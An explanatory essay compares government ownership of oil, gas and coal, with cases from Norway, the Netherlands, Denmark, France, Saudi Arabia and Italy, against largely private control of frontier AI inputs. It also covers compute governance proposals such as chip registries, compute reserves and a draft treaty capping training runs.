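# State ownership of underground fuels and private control of frontier AI inputs as levers on supply

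## Who owns underground fuels and who holds the inputs to frontier AI

In most countries the state owns the oil, gas and coal under the land and seabed, and nobody may extract them without its permission. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models, depends on specialised chips, skilled people, large collections of data, and methods that companies can publish or keep secret. These inputs are mostly in private hands. A government that wants less oil in future can, at least in principle, decline to license new fields. People disagree about whether any government has, or could have, a comparable power over frontier AI.

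A supply lever is a legal power by which a government can directly limit how much of something people produce. Fuel taxes and efficiency standards act on demand instead. Some hold that owning the subsoil gives governments a lever with no counterpart in AI. Others think that control over chips is an equivalent lever, and still others want governments to own AI inputs outright.

### Oil, gas and coal

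The US Department of the Interior's *Ownership* page describes private ownership of minerals as peculiar to the United States and says that underground fuels belong to the national government in nearly every other country. *Private Landlord-Tenant Relationship in British Coal and American Oil*, a study of mineral leases, also describes public ownership as the rule worldwide, but notes that British coal and American oil both developed on privately owned minerals. It ranks these as by far the most important extractive industries in modern economic history. Britain nationalised its coal in the ground in 1938.

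Norway put state ownership of petroleum into law in 1963 and did the same for onshore deposits in 1973, according to a legal guide from Chambers. The current Petroleum Act, in the English version published by the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, gives the state "the proprietary right to subsea petroleum deposits". Only the state may explore or produce without a licence. The government can invite applications and still reject them all, because under section 3-5 the King (in practice, the cabinet) "is not obliged to grant any production licence". A company that gets one has the exclusive right to drill in a defined area and owns the petroleum it produces. Ownership therefore passes from the state to the company at production, after several stages of licensing.

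In the United States, individuals, companies, tribes and every level of government can own minerals. The Interior Department traces this to the nineteenth century, when Congress wanted settlers in the West. The homestead acts and the General Mining Law of 1872 let private owners acquire federal land along with the resources in it. In the twentieth century, Congress began to keep particular minerals, and eventually the remaining public land, under federal ownership.

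The surface of a piece of land and the minerals below it can also have different owners, which the department calls a split estate. The federal government owns the minerals under 57 million acres where someone else owns the surface, an area a little larger than Utah. A single mine or oil field often spans several kinds of owner. Ownership is simpler offshore, where states generally own the first three miles of seabed and the federal government owns the rest, out to at least 200 nautical miles.

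A president who wants to stop new drilling can withhold federal leases in the deep waters of the Gulf, but not under a private ranch in Texas, where drilling doesn't require one. Private ownership also gave American oil the rule of capture, which lets landowners keep whatever their wells bring up, even oil that has drained from a neighbor's land.

Permanent sovereignty over natural resources is the principle in international law that peoples and nations may decide for themselves what happens to the natural wealth of their territory. It sounds like state ownership but is not quite the same. The classic statement is the UN General Assembly's Resolution 1803 (XVII) of December 1962. The United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, a procedural history, traces the principle to two debates of the early 1950s, one about financing development in poor countries and the other about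 the right to self-determination. Chile connected the two in 1952 by proposing that self-determination should include sovereignty over resources, and in 1961 it drafted the text that became the basis for the resolution's eight principles.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962) by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. France and South Africa voted against it, and the Soviet Union and its allies were among those abstaining. Britain and the United States voted in favour. American landowners kept their oil because the resolution did not transfer any minerals to states. Its second paragraph concerns the rules that nations may set for the "authorization, restriction or prohibition" of exploration and development. Its fourth allows a state to nationalise or expropriate on grounds of public utility, security or national interest, provided that the owner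 receives "appropriate compensation", which implies that sovereignty over a resource does not already make the state its owner.

### Compute, talent, data and methods

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and a few firms control the critical stages of the chips' supply chain. Compute is the easiest of the four inputs to count.

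In the dataset Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and machines with mixed ownership or funding make up the remainder. The rising cost of leading machines explains much of this shift. Summit, a US government machine that was among the leaders in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the largest known system in March 2025 and had an estimated $7 billion of hardware. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

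These percentages are uncertain. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, so adding one large system could change the shares noticeably. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are probably private and the true shift is, if anything, larger.

Newer data also indicate that private companies own most AI compute, although they measure something slightly different. The research group Epoch AI counts chips sold and assigns them to owners. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held roughly a quarter, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent. This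 series does not separate public owners from private ones, so it cannot update the 15 percent figure, but it implies a private share above 71 percent because xAI and smaller cloud firms also own chips.

The European Union's EuroHPC programme pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states and has been adapting them for AI training since a 2024 amendment. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the programme but still puts academic and public-interest users orders of magnitude below the few organisations that can train frontier models. Singapore has committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). This is around US$200 million, about the price of the Summit supercomputer.

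Owning chips and building frontier models are also often separate businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

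In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. Much of the rest ran systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts for people's feeds. Chip owners can also rent their hardware to other developers, as xAI did in 2026 when it agreed to rent the whole of its first Colossus data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. This arrangement is a little like a split estate, because a government that wants to stop a training run may have to deal with both the company that owns the hardware and the company using it.

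Talent means the researchers and engineers who know how to build these models. Most of them work for the same few companies, but an employment contract gives a company only weak control because employees can leave. When Meta was trying to catch up in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages and, according to the same Epoch newsletter, personally delivered soup to some of them.

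Nobody has comparable ownership figures for data. Developers train on text and images from the public web, collections they license, and material their users and contractors produce. The legal rights to this material are divided among authors, publishers, platforms and users, while the developer holds a copy that it uses for training.

Methods are the designs, code and know-how used to turn the other inputs into a model. Companies keep some of them as trade secrets. Others have been published and can't be made secret again. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It has since improved models in biology, robotics and audio.

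### Title and regulatory power

Governments have title to most of the world's underground fuels, meaning they legally own them. They have only regulatory power over most AI chips, meaning they can restrict what people do with the chips but do not own them. Regulatory power is also the most they could ever have over researchers, because nobody can own a person.

Government inaction holds back production when the state owns the fuel, but not when private companies hold the inputs to AI. If a Norwegian ministry doesn't act on a drilling application, the company can't drill, because the state owns the oil. A company with enough chips can train a model without waiting for a government decision, unless a law requires a licence.

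Refusing is also harder for a regulator than for an owner. An owner who declines to sell takes nothing from anybody, whereas a regulator needs a statute that authorises the restriction and usually has to give reasons that a court can review. In the United States, it may also have to pay compensation if a court finds the restriction severe enough to count as a taking of private property.

State ownership gives a government the most control before it grants a licence. Under section 3-9 of the Norwegian act, a company that has done the exploration work it promised can demand an extension of its licence, as a rule for up to 30 years and in some cases for up to 50. A government that regrets granting the licence in year five is in much the same position as any other regulator facing a private right.

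Legislatures can also gain the owner's advantage without owning anything. Governments require approval before anyone sells a new medicine or starts up a nuclear reactor, so these activities stay prohibited unless the government acts. If a permit law for AI could do the same, the remaining advantages of ownership would mostly concern compensation, court review and political habit. The comparison between fuels and AI depends mainly on how large those advantages are.

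### Four questions for any supply lever

More than 25 nations are developing the proposed Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31* page. As Amnesty International (2026) summarizes it, the treaty would end the expansion of oil, gas and coal, wind down existing production with wealthy countries going first, and speed a fair shift to renewable energy. It raises the question of who holds the inputs to frontier AI, because most governments that signed it would be promising to leave their own property in the ground, while governments that signed a similar treaty on frontier AI would be promising to restrain how companies use property the companies own.

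Four questions help to compare levers as different as these.

A Norwegian oil field needs the government's consent before production starts. A field under private land in Texas needs the mineral owner's consent and any permits the law requires. A large AI training run needs the consent of whoever owns the chips, and it needs a government's consent only if a law requires it.

A company that Norway refuses access to a reservoir cannot reach it from Denmark, although the company's customers can buy their oil from another country. A developer that cannot get chips in one country may be able to rent them in another. The choice of countries is narrow for now. Pilz and colleagues found about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. They also warn that location does not determine who has access, since customers can use many of these machines remotely.

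Governments can monitor fuel extraction more easily than the use of AI chips. Drilling platforms are hard to hide, and a state that collects royalties has to measure output anyway. Outside researchers who try to count AI chips miss most of the supercomputers, and Epoch's total for China excludes smuggled chips. A government that can demand company records should get a better count, but the count would not show whether the chips were training a frontier model or doing something unrelated, such as ranking photographs.

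A government with the legal power to restrict production may still prefer to allow it. Section 4-1 of Norway's Petroleum Act requires companies to extract "as much as possible of the petroleum in place", within the limits of sound economics, and the act lists revenue for the country among the purposes of managing the resource. A government that hopes for growth, tax receipts or military advantage from AI likewise has reasons to allow its development, and any decision to refuse would have to survive later elections.

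## The case that owning the subsoil gives governments a lever AI lacks

The argument that governments have a lever over fuels but not over AI starts from an owner's power to stop production by doing nothing. In Norway, a new oil field can go ahead only if parliament opens the area, the cabinet awards a licence and the energy ministry approves a development plan, so any of the three can hold it up.

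Interest in the lever comes mainly from climate policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Tackle Climate Change, Keep Fossil Fuels in the Ground* (2021) argues that governments have tried to reduce demand for fossil fuels but neglected supply. The phrase "fossil fuels" doesn't appear in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The article cites a *Nature* study which found that, to meet the agreement's targets, producers would have to leave at least 90 percent of coal reserves and 60 percent of oil and gas reserves unextracted by 2050. That would require someone to refuse permission to extract them, which the state can do in most countries.

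### What the state can refuse at each stage

Norwegian Petroleum's official guide, *The Petroleum Act and the licensing system*, sets out the stages of Norway's licensing system in order. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's English version of the Petroleum Act gives the legal detail.

Parliament first has to open an area of seabed. Before it votes, the energy ministry assesses the likely effects on the environment, the economy and local communities, and anyone with an interest gets at least three months to comment. Parliament can then leave the area closed, and at that stage no company has a right to anything in it.

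Once an area is open, the ministry may grant a survey licence, normally for three calendar years. The holder may look for signs of petroleum but gets no exclusive right to the area and no priority later. The state can award the same area to a competitor without owing the first company anything, including a refund of its fees.

The government then holds a bidding round and chooses which blocks of seabed companies can apply for. In little-explored areas, companies nominate blocks, the Offshore Directorate reviews them, and the government makes the final choice. It has generally waited for results from the first wells before offering more blocks nearby. In well-explored areas, companies can apply each year for any unlicensed seabed. The government can leave blocks out of either kind of round, or decide not to hold one.

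Norway's cabinet can reject every application for a production licence, and it can attach conditions to those it accepts, including a share for the state. A single licence covers both exploration drilling and production, and its first period, of up to ten years, is for exploration. Once a company holds the licence, it has something to lose. The ministry may still postpone drilling or development, but the company can then ask for extra time on its licence.

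A company that wants to produce oil it has found must submit a development plan. Until the ministry approves the plan, the company may not start construction or sign major contracts without special consent. The largest projects also go before parliament. This timing helps the state because it can reject the plan before the company has paid for a platform.

Besides the plan, the ministry approves a production schedule and sets how much the company may produce in each fixed period. Under section 4-4, the cabinet can later impose a lower schedule when "important interests of society" require it, and the ministry must then try to spread the cut fairly across the affected fields.

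The state has the least control at renewal, because a company that has done its promised work is entitled to a first extension. After that, the ministry may extend the licence again if there are particular reasons, and may otherwise let it lapse. The state may then take over the fixed installations, and the cabinet decides whether to pay for them.

### Why refusing usually takes nothing from anyone

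A state that owns the oil can normally refuse a company a drilling licence without paying compensation, even if the company has spent money on geologists and paperwork. Unlike an American landowner facing a drilling ban, the company never owned the oil or had a right to drill for it.

Delay also favours whoever wants less production, because oil and gas fields deplete as companies extract from them. If a state issues no new licences, its output will eventually fall without any further decision, whereas a trained AI model doesn't deplete with use.

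This strongest version of the position is more accurate about the law than about what governments usually do. Norway has held licensing rounds for new areas since 1965, normally every other year. It has also held a round for mature areas every year since 2003, for a total of 23 by 2025, and as a rule it doesn't withdraw areas from that system. Legally, no new licences are issued unless ministers act, but in practice they issue them every year. A government that wanted to stop would have to break with a routine that companies, suppliers and coastal towns expect to continue.

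### Groningen, from 54 billion cubic metres to closure

The Groningen field in the northern Netherlands was once Europe's largest source of natural gas. According to Natural Gas World's *Goodbye Groningen* (2024), the field's output peaked at more than 80 billion cubic metres a year in the mid-1970s. In the early 2010s, people expected it to last until around 2080.

Removing gas from the Groningen field makes the ground settle, which causes earthquakes. They are small by international standards but have damaged thousands of homes. The strongest tremor on record came in 2012, and output rose the next year. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the government and the companies had gravely underestimated the danger to residents, according to Gas Processing News' *Netherlands to end Groningen gas production by Oct 1* (2023).

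The first large cut followed protests. In January 2014 the government lowered output and promised €1.2 billion in compensation over five years, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Groningen Oil and Gas Field (Netherlands)*. In late 2015 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, imposed a lower ceiling on output for the following year. DutchNews.nl (2015) put the cost to the treasury at €1.5 billion and quoted the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem: "The more the gas supply is reduced, the more it costs us."

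In March 2018, after another strong earthquake, the prime minister, Mark Rutte, announced that Groningen's gas production would fall to about 12 billion cubic metres within four or five years and to zero by 2030, according to Reuters' *Netherlands to halt gas production at Groningen by 2030* (2018). Production fell faster than planned, and the field was nearly idle by 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine set off an energy crisis. That June the cabinet declared the first stage of a gas emergency and lifted its limits on coal-fired power stations, but it did not raise Groningen's output, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Groningen gas field on the back burner in October* (2022) explains. In September it announced a further cut, according to DutchNews.nl's *Groningen gas production to be further reduced, despite energy crisis* (2022). The gas trading company GasTerra records that the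 field was last put on standby during a cold spell in January 2024, before it closed permanently that April.

| Period | Billion cubic metres | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.8 produced | Reuters |
| 2014 and 2015 | 42.5 a year, as planned in January 2014 | Global Energy Monitor |
| 2015 | 33, after further cuts | DutchNews.nl |
| 2016 | 27 at most | DutchNews.nl |
| 2018 | 21.6 | Reuters |
| June 2022 | 4.5 a year | Government of the Netherlands |
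| October 2022 to October 2023 | 2.8 at most | DutchNews.nl |
| From 19 April 2024 | 0 | GasTerra |

About 450 billion cubic metres of gas remain under Groningen, more than eight years of production at the 2013 rate. That gas was worth roughly €70 billion in 2018, according to NL Times' *€1 billion promised to Groningen gas mining area* (2018). Few governments have given up this much fuel when they could easily have sold it.

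Closing the field in 2024 did not reduce Dutch gas consumption that year. Statistics Netherlands' *No change in natural gas consumption in 2024* (2025) reports that domestic extraction fell by 17 percent while consumption held steady. Imports of liquefied gas had grown from just under 10 billion cubic metres in 2021 to about 21 billion in 2024, partly because of the loss of Russian pipeline gas.

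Groningen also makes it harder to argue that state ownership was what mattered. Shell and ExxonMobil, the companies behind the field's operator, at first wanted the government to pay for the gas they would have to leave in the ground. Official documents valued it at between €50 billion and €120 billion, according to NL Times' *Shell, Exxon wants compensation from Dutch gov't for Groningen gas left un-extracted*. In June 2018 the companies agreed not to claim compensation. When the economy minister, Eric Wiebes, announced the deal, he said that the gas "is the property of the oil companies", according to the trade publication Hart Energy.

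If Wiebes was right, the Dutch state closed Groningen through regulation and good negotiation, and its ownership of the gas had little to do with it. The state also couldn't close the field by doing nothing, because ministers had to decide on each cut and the final closure needed a law, which the Senate approved. The settlement hasn't ended the arguments. In February 2024 Shell and ExxonMobil asked arbitrators to rule on what they and the government had agreed in 2018 and 2019, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Shell and ExxonMobil request arbitration panel to rule* (2024).

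### Denmark, France and Saudi Arabia

Denmark comes closer to the pure case of a state that stops offering licences. In December 2020 a broad majority in parliament cancelled the country's eighth licensing round and all later ones, and set 2050 as the end of production. According to the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Denmark introduces cutoff date of 2050 for oil and gas extraction* (2020), two smaller licensing schemes stayed open, subject to the same end date. Elabdi, Noack and Mufson (2020) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Denmark Sets Deadline To End Oil Production* that companies with existing licences could keep using them until 2050.

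Denmark's decision to end licensing was fairly cheap. Reuters (2020) reported the ministry's estimate of the total loss as 13 billion kroner ($2.1 billion), with a warning that the figure was uncertain. That is a little more than twice what Denmark earned from the North Sea in 2019. The oil company Total had pulled out of the eighth licensing round two months earlier, leaving a single applicant, according to Hart Energy. The case shows that a state can end licensing without paying anyone, but it is weaker evidence of what a government would do if many companies were eager to bid.

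France put its refusal into a statute, so a later government that wants to license again must first change the law. *Loi n° 2017-1839 du 30/12/17* (Ineris, 2017) bars the state from granting new exploration permits for oil, gas or coal and from extending any production concession beyond 1 January 2040. It applied even to pending applications.

The 2017 law treated companies that already held an exploration permit more favourably. It kept their right under French mining law to a concession for any workable deposit they find while the permit lasts, which the Conseil d'État (2019), the highest administrative court, set out in a later case. These concessions also end in 2040, unless a company can show that it needs longer to recover its costs.

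Saudi Arabia gives instructions directly to a company it controls. In March 2020 the energy ministry told Aramco, the national oil company, to raise its production capacity to 13 million barrels a day. In January 2024 the ministry told it to keep capacity at 12 million, as Argaam's *Aramco directed to maintain maximum output at 12M bpd* (2024) reported. In its short announcement, Aramco gave no reason for the change and noted that, under a 2017 law, the state decides the company's capacity.

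The instruction applied to Aramco's future production capacity, so it did not remove any oil from the market at the time. The energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, later attributed the decision to the energy transition and said the country had plenty of spare capacity. As owner, the state can restore the expansion with another letter, and Argus Media's *Energy transition behind Saudi expansion halt* (2024) reports that the minister did not rule out returning to it.

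### When a refusal does take something

The main objection to the argument is that refusing a company can cost a government money well before the company produces anything, as Italy found with Ombrina Mare, an oil and gas field in the Adriatic.

Rockhopper Exploration, a British company, paid about €36 million in 2014 for the firms that held an exploration permit for the field. Those firms had applied for a production concession in 2008 and were still waiting for a decision. Italy banned drilling within 12 miles of the coast in 2010, then exempted pending applications in 2012. A 2015 law removed the exemption, and the ministry rejected the application in January 2016. This chronology comes from *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*, an AI-generated summary of the published decisions.

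Rockhopper brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In August 2022 a tribunal found that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the company and ordered it to pay €190 million plus interest, according to Climate Case Chart. The award was more than five times what Rockhopper had paid, because the tribunal based most of the damages on what the field would have earned.

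Italy had to pay even though it had never granted the concession, because the tribunal found that Rockhopper already had a right to receive it under Italian law. In the tribunal's view, an environment ministry decree of August 2015 created that right, and the rejection five months later took it away. One of the arbitrators wrote separately that a claim based only on the company's legitimate expectations would have failed. On this reasoning, a state can still reject an applicant without paying compensation, provided the applicant doesn't already have a right to the licence under that state's law.

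In June 2025 a review committee annulled the entire award because the arbitrator Rockhopper appointed had not disclosed that Italy once prosecuted him. The committee did not decide whether Italy should have paid. Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment and was due €31 million under the policy, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). Rockhopper then began a new case at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

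The new tribunal, chaired by former ICSID head Meg Kinnear, has not yet ruled. IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* says that a ruling against Italy could expose other states to large claims over similar bans, while a ruling for Italy would strengthen their right to restrict extraction.

A state can avoid much of this risk by writing its laws carefully. Norway's survey licence does not guarantee a right to produce. In France, a company in Rockhopper's position would probably have kept its right to a concession, with an end date. Denmark did not change existing licences. But this caution also allows Denmark and France to continue producing for decades after deciding to stop.

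### Why AI would have no equivalent

The other half of the argument is that a government cannot block any stage of AI just by withholding a grant. The Council on Foreign Relations article covers only fuels, so the premises about AI have to come from other sources.

One premise is that the inputs to AI are privately owned. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a draft treaty to halt AI development before it produced systems far more capable than people. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt. He compared AI with nuclear weapons and noted that governments own and operate the weapons, while private companies, mostly large ones, do most of the work on AI. AI differs in the same way from oil in Norway, which the state owns.

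The case also assumes that AI developers need no permission to begin training. Scher's proposed treaty would ban training above a set amount of computing power and require monitoring of medium-sized training. It would have to create for AI the kind of prohibition that the Norwegian Petroleum Act already contains for oil.

The argument also depends on the inputs being movable and reproducible. Scher's draft would require owners to report any group of chips equivalent to eight of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $200,000 to $300,000. He expects governments to find large data centres easily but small ones to be much harder to find. Methods are harder still to control, because barring one company from using a method doesn't stop others who know it. He points out that a limit on chips alone would let progress continue through better algorithms, so his treaty would also restrict AI research.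 He calls verifying this one of the plan's weak points.

Despite this, Scher thinks governments still have some power, because they could track new chips. By his rough estimate, only about three factories make the chips' most important part. His view therefore supports some of the argument's premises but gives little support to its conclusion.

Ownership matters most to the premise about permission, because a state that owns the fuel can refuse permission without taking anything from a company. It matters less to the premises about moving chips and copying methods, since both would be just as easy if a government owned the chips and methods. AI companies have already bought or rented their chips and trained their models. They are well past the point Rockhopper had reached, so refusing them permission now would take something from them.

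This argument is good for existing models and data centres but weaker for future ones. Requiring companies to get permission before training a model much larger than any they have now would take less from them than ordering them to withdraw a product with paying customers. Many of the chips for such a model might not exist yet.

The slowness of the fuel lever is a bigger problem for the comparison. Denmark gave its industry 30 years to end production, and France gave its own 22. A company that wins a Norwegian licence today could, under the ordinary rules, hold it for 40. Scher worries that if the United States relied on its lead over China, it might have only a couple of months to solve the safety problems of very advanced AI. Somebody with that worry would have little use for a power that works by letting old permissions expire, and would want something closer to what the Dutch government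 did at Groningen. It ordered a working field to produce less and eventually to stop, even though the minister in charge said that the gas belonged to the companies.

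## The case that computing power gives governments an equivalent lever

The small number of factories that make AI chips also supports a more hopeful view of what governments could do. On this view, governments don't need to own the inputs to AI, because training a frontier model requires a great many chips, and chips are easier to control than anything else a developer needs.

Tim Hwang drew attention to the role of chips in 2018, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the argument its usual form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The group of 19, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. They disagree among themselves about which policies would be wise, and their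 extended comparison is with uranium rather than oil.

### What makes compute governable

The argument depends on developers continuing to need compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the amount used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Researchers have also found scaling laws, fairly regular relationships in which a model's performance improves predictably as developers increase its size, training data and compute. But some specialised models with dangerous uses need very little compute, so a limit on chips wouldn't affect them.

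Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Oil platforms are easier to identify because they have only one purpose. Most large data centres contain ordinary computers, and satellite photographs don't show which data centres are training AI.

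Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two customers can't use the same capacity at the same time. The same is true of oil, but not of a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. But the holder of a chip is usually a company rather than a government.

Regulators can measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that a chip performs. The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the number of seconds. A government could cap the compute used for training much as Norway sets production schedules for oil. Unlike a barrel of oil, however, a given number of operations becomes more useful every year, because better algorithms let developers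 get a more capable model from it.

Sastry and colleagues want governments to act before training because a finished model is much harder to control. Running one copy takes relatively few chips, and copies can spread anywhere once someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A state likewise controls oil most easily before it leaves the ground.

### From lithography machine to data centre

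Dozens of countries produce oil. The most advanced AI chips pass through a handful of companies, and at one stage through a single one.

That company is ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use light to print very fine circuit patterns on silicon, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Dutch government has jurisdiction over ASML, so it can stop the company from exporting them.

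The machines go to foundries, factories that make chips designed by other companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, according to Scher and colleagues (2025). Most AI chips are made with one generation of TSMC's technology, which probably only two or three plants can run.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. Two or three companies dominate this market. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. Memory matters especially to China, which is building its own supply chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page carries a September 2026 estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could be around 1 percent by 2028.

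Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. Sastry and colleagues say it has over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor most developers use. That figure excludes Google's TPUs, so Nvidia's share of all AI compute is lower.

The finished chips go into data centres. The country hosting a data centre has jurisdiction over the building and its power supply, and the owner's home country has jurisdiction over the owner. The American companies that own most of the world's AI compute must therefore follow American law wherever their data centres are.

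A customer that can't buy Norwegian oil can buy someone else's, but a foundry that can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML has no other supplier. The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, therefore has more control over the world supply of these machines than any oil-producing state has over the world supply of oil. But this control covers only future chips. A state that stops licensing oil extraction keeps its remaining oil underground, whereas blocking machine exports leaves existing chips in private hands and in use.

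Chips age, which helps the case somewhat. Scher and colleagues give their typical life as only a few years, so a halt in production would eventually reduce the usable stock, probably sooner than Denmark's 30-year deadline will end its oil production, though owners would presumably keep old chips running longer if they couldn't replace them.

### How countries divide the compute

The United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS took the figure from 2025 data by Pilz and colleagues, so it isn't a newer count.

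In April 2026, the think tank CNAS launched its *Sovereign AI Index* of government-backed AI projects. According to its methodology, the index leaves out American and Chinese projects, so it can't show how the world's compute is divided. It is more useful for showing how far other countries depend on the United States and China.

By June 2026 the index covered 185 projects, and 59 percent of them involved infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. CNAS (2026) put infrastructure at 80 percent of projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. The money is much less evenly spread than the projects, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the investment governments have disclosed, although these totals mix announced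 plans with money already spent.

Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of all the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud, for instance, uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and Oracle operates it. This lets Abu Dhabi keep its data at home, but it still needs American companies for replacement chips and for the cloud service itself.

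### Turning compute into a licence to train

Existing rules on compute mostly require companies to provide information. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both measures relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. Reports can help a government decide where to look, but a developer that files one may continue training.

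A chip registry would give governments better information about where AI chips are. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer in an international ledger, and inspectors could check whether the chips were at their recorded locations. Governments could also require cloud companies to refuse large computing jobs from customers who hadn't passed a safety audit, and this would be closer to licensing than a registry is.

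A government could limit supply directly by capping the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Sastry and colleagues warn that this would raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute, and discourage investment in new factories. A cap also would not let the government choose who gets the chips. Tradable permits would have the same weakness. The government would fix the total compute available for training and let companies trade shares of it, as power stations trade carbon allowances, and the richest developers would probably end up with most of it.

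A "compute reserve" would give officials more choice. One government or a group of them would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell them or rent out their capacity at whatever pace seemed safe. Sastry and colleagues compare this with OPEC and the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. In their illustration, officials review the evidence every six months and might release half of the chips companies have ordered while keeping the rest for at least another six months. Stored chips lose value as better ones appear, so officials might rent them out for less risky work in the meantime.

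They also concede that society rarely trusts officials to set the pace of an entire technical field. Officials routinely have this sort of power over oil, as Saudi Arabia's instructions to Aramco show.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a Norwegian production licence. A coalition led by the United States and China would set limits according to the size of each training run:

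| Size of training run | Rule under the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' written approval and approved techniques only | About a week to two years |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |
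| Further training of an existing model, over 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Under the draft, the largest cluster that anyone could keep without monitoring is 16 H100s or equivalent chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The times in the table assume that each chip runs at half capacity and performs about 10^15 useful operations a second.

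Each country would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities and register them, with updates at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips elsewhere. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the coalition's council could limit annual production so that no country built up a stockpile and then withdrew.

A training run in the middle range would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Officials could also pause a run already under way if the model showed worrying abilities. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, treated 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, unless the agency asked for more time. Under the later draft, a developer who hears nothing can't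 train. Officials could therefore prevent training by not acting, the same power Norway has over its oil, without transferring any chips to the state.

The chips would remain privately owned. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might consolidate the chips using its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. Denmark paid nothing to stop offering oil licences, so the draft could be more expensive to carry out than a refusal to issue licences by a state that owns its fuel.

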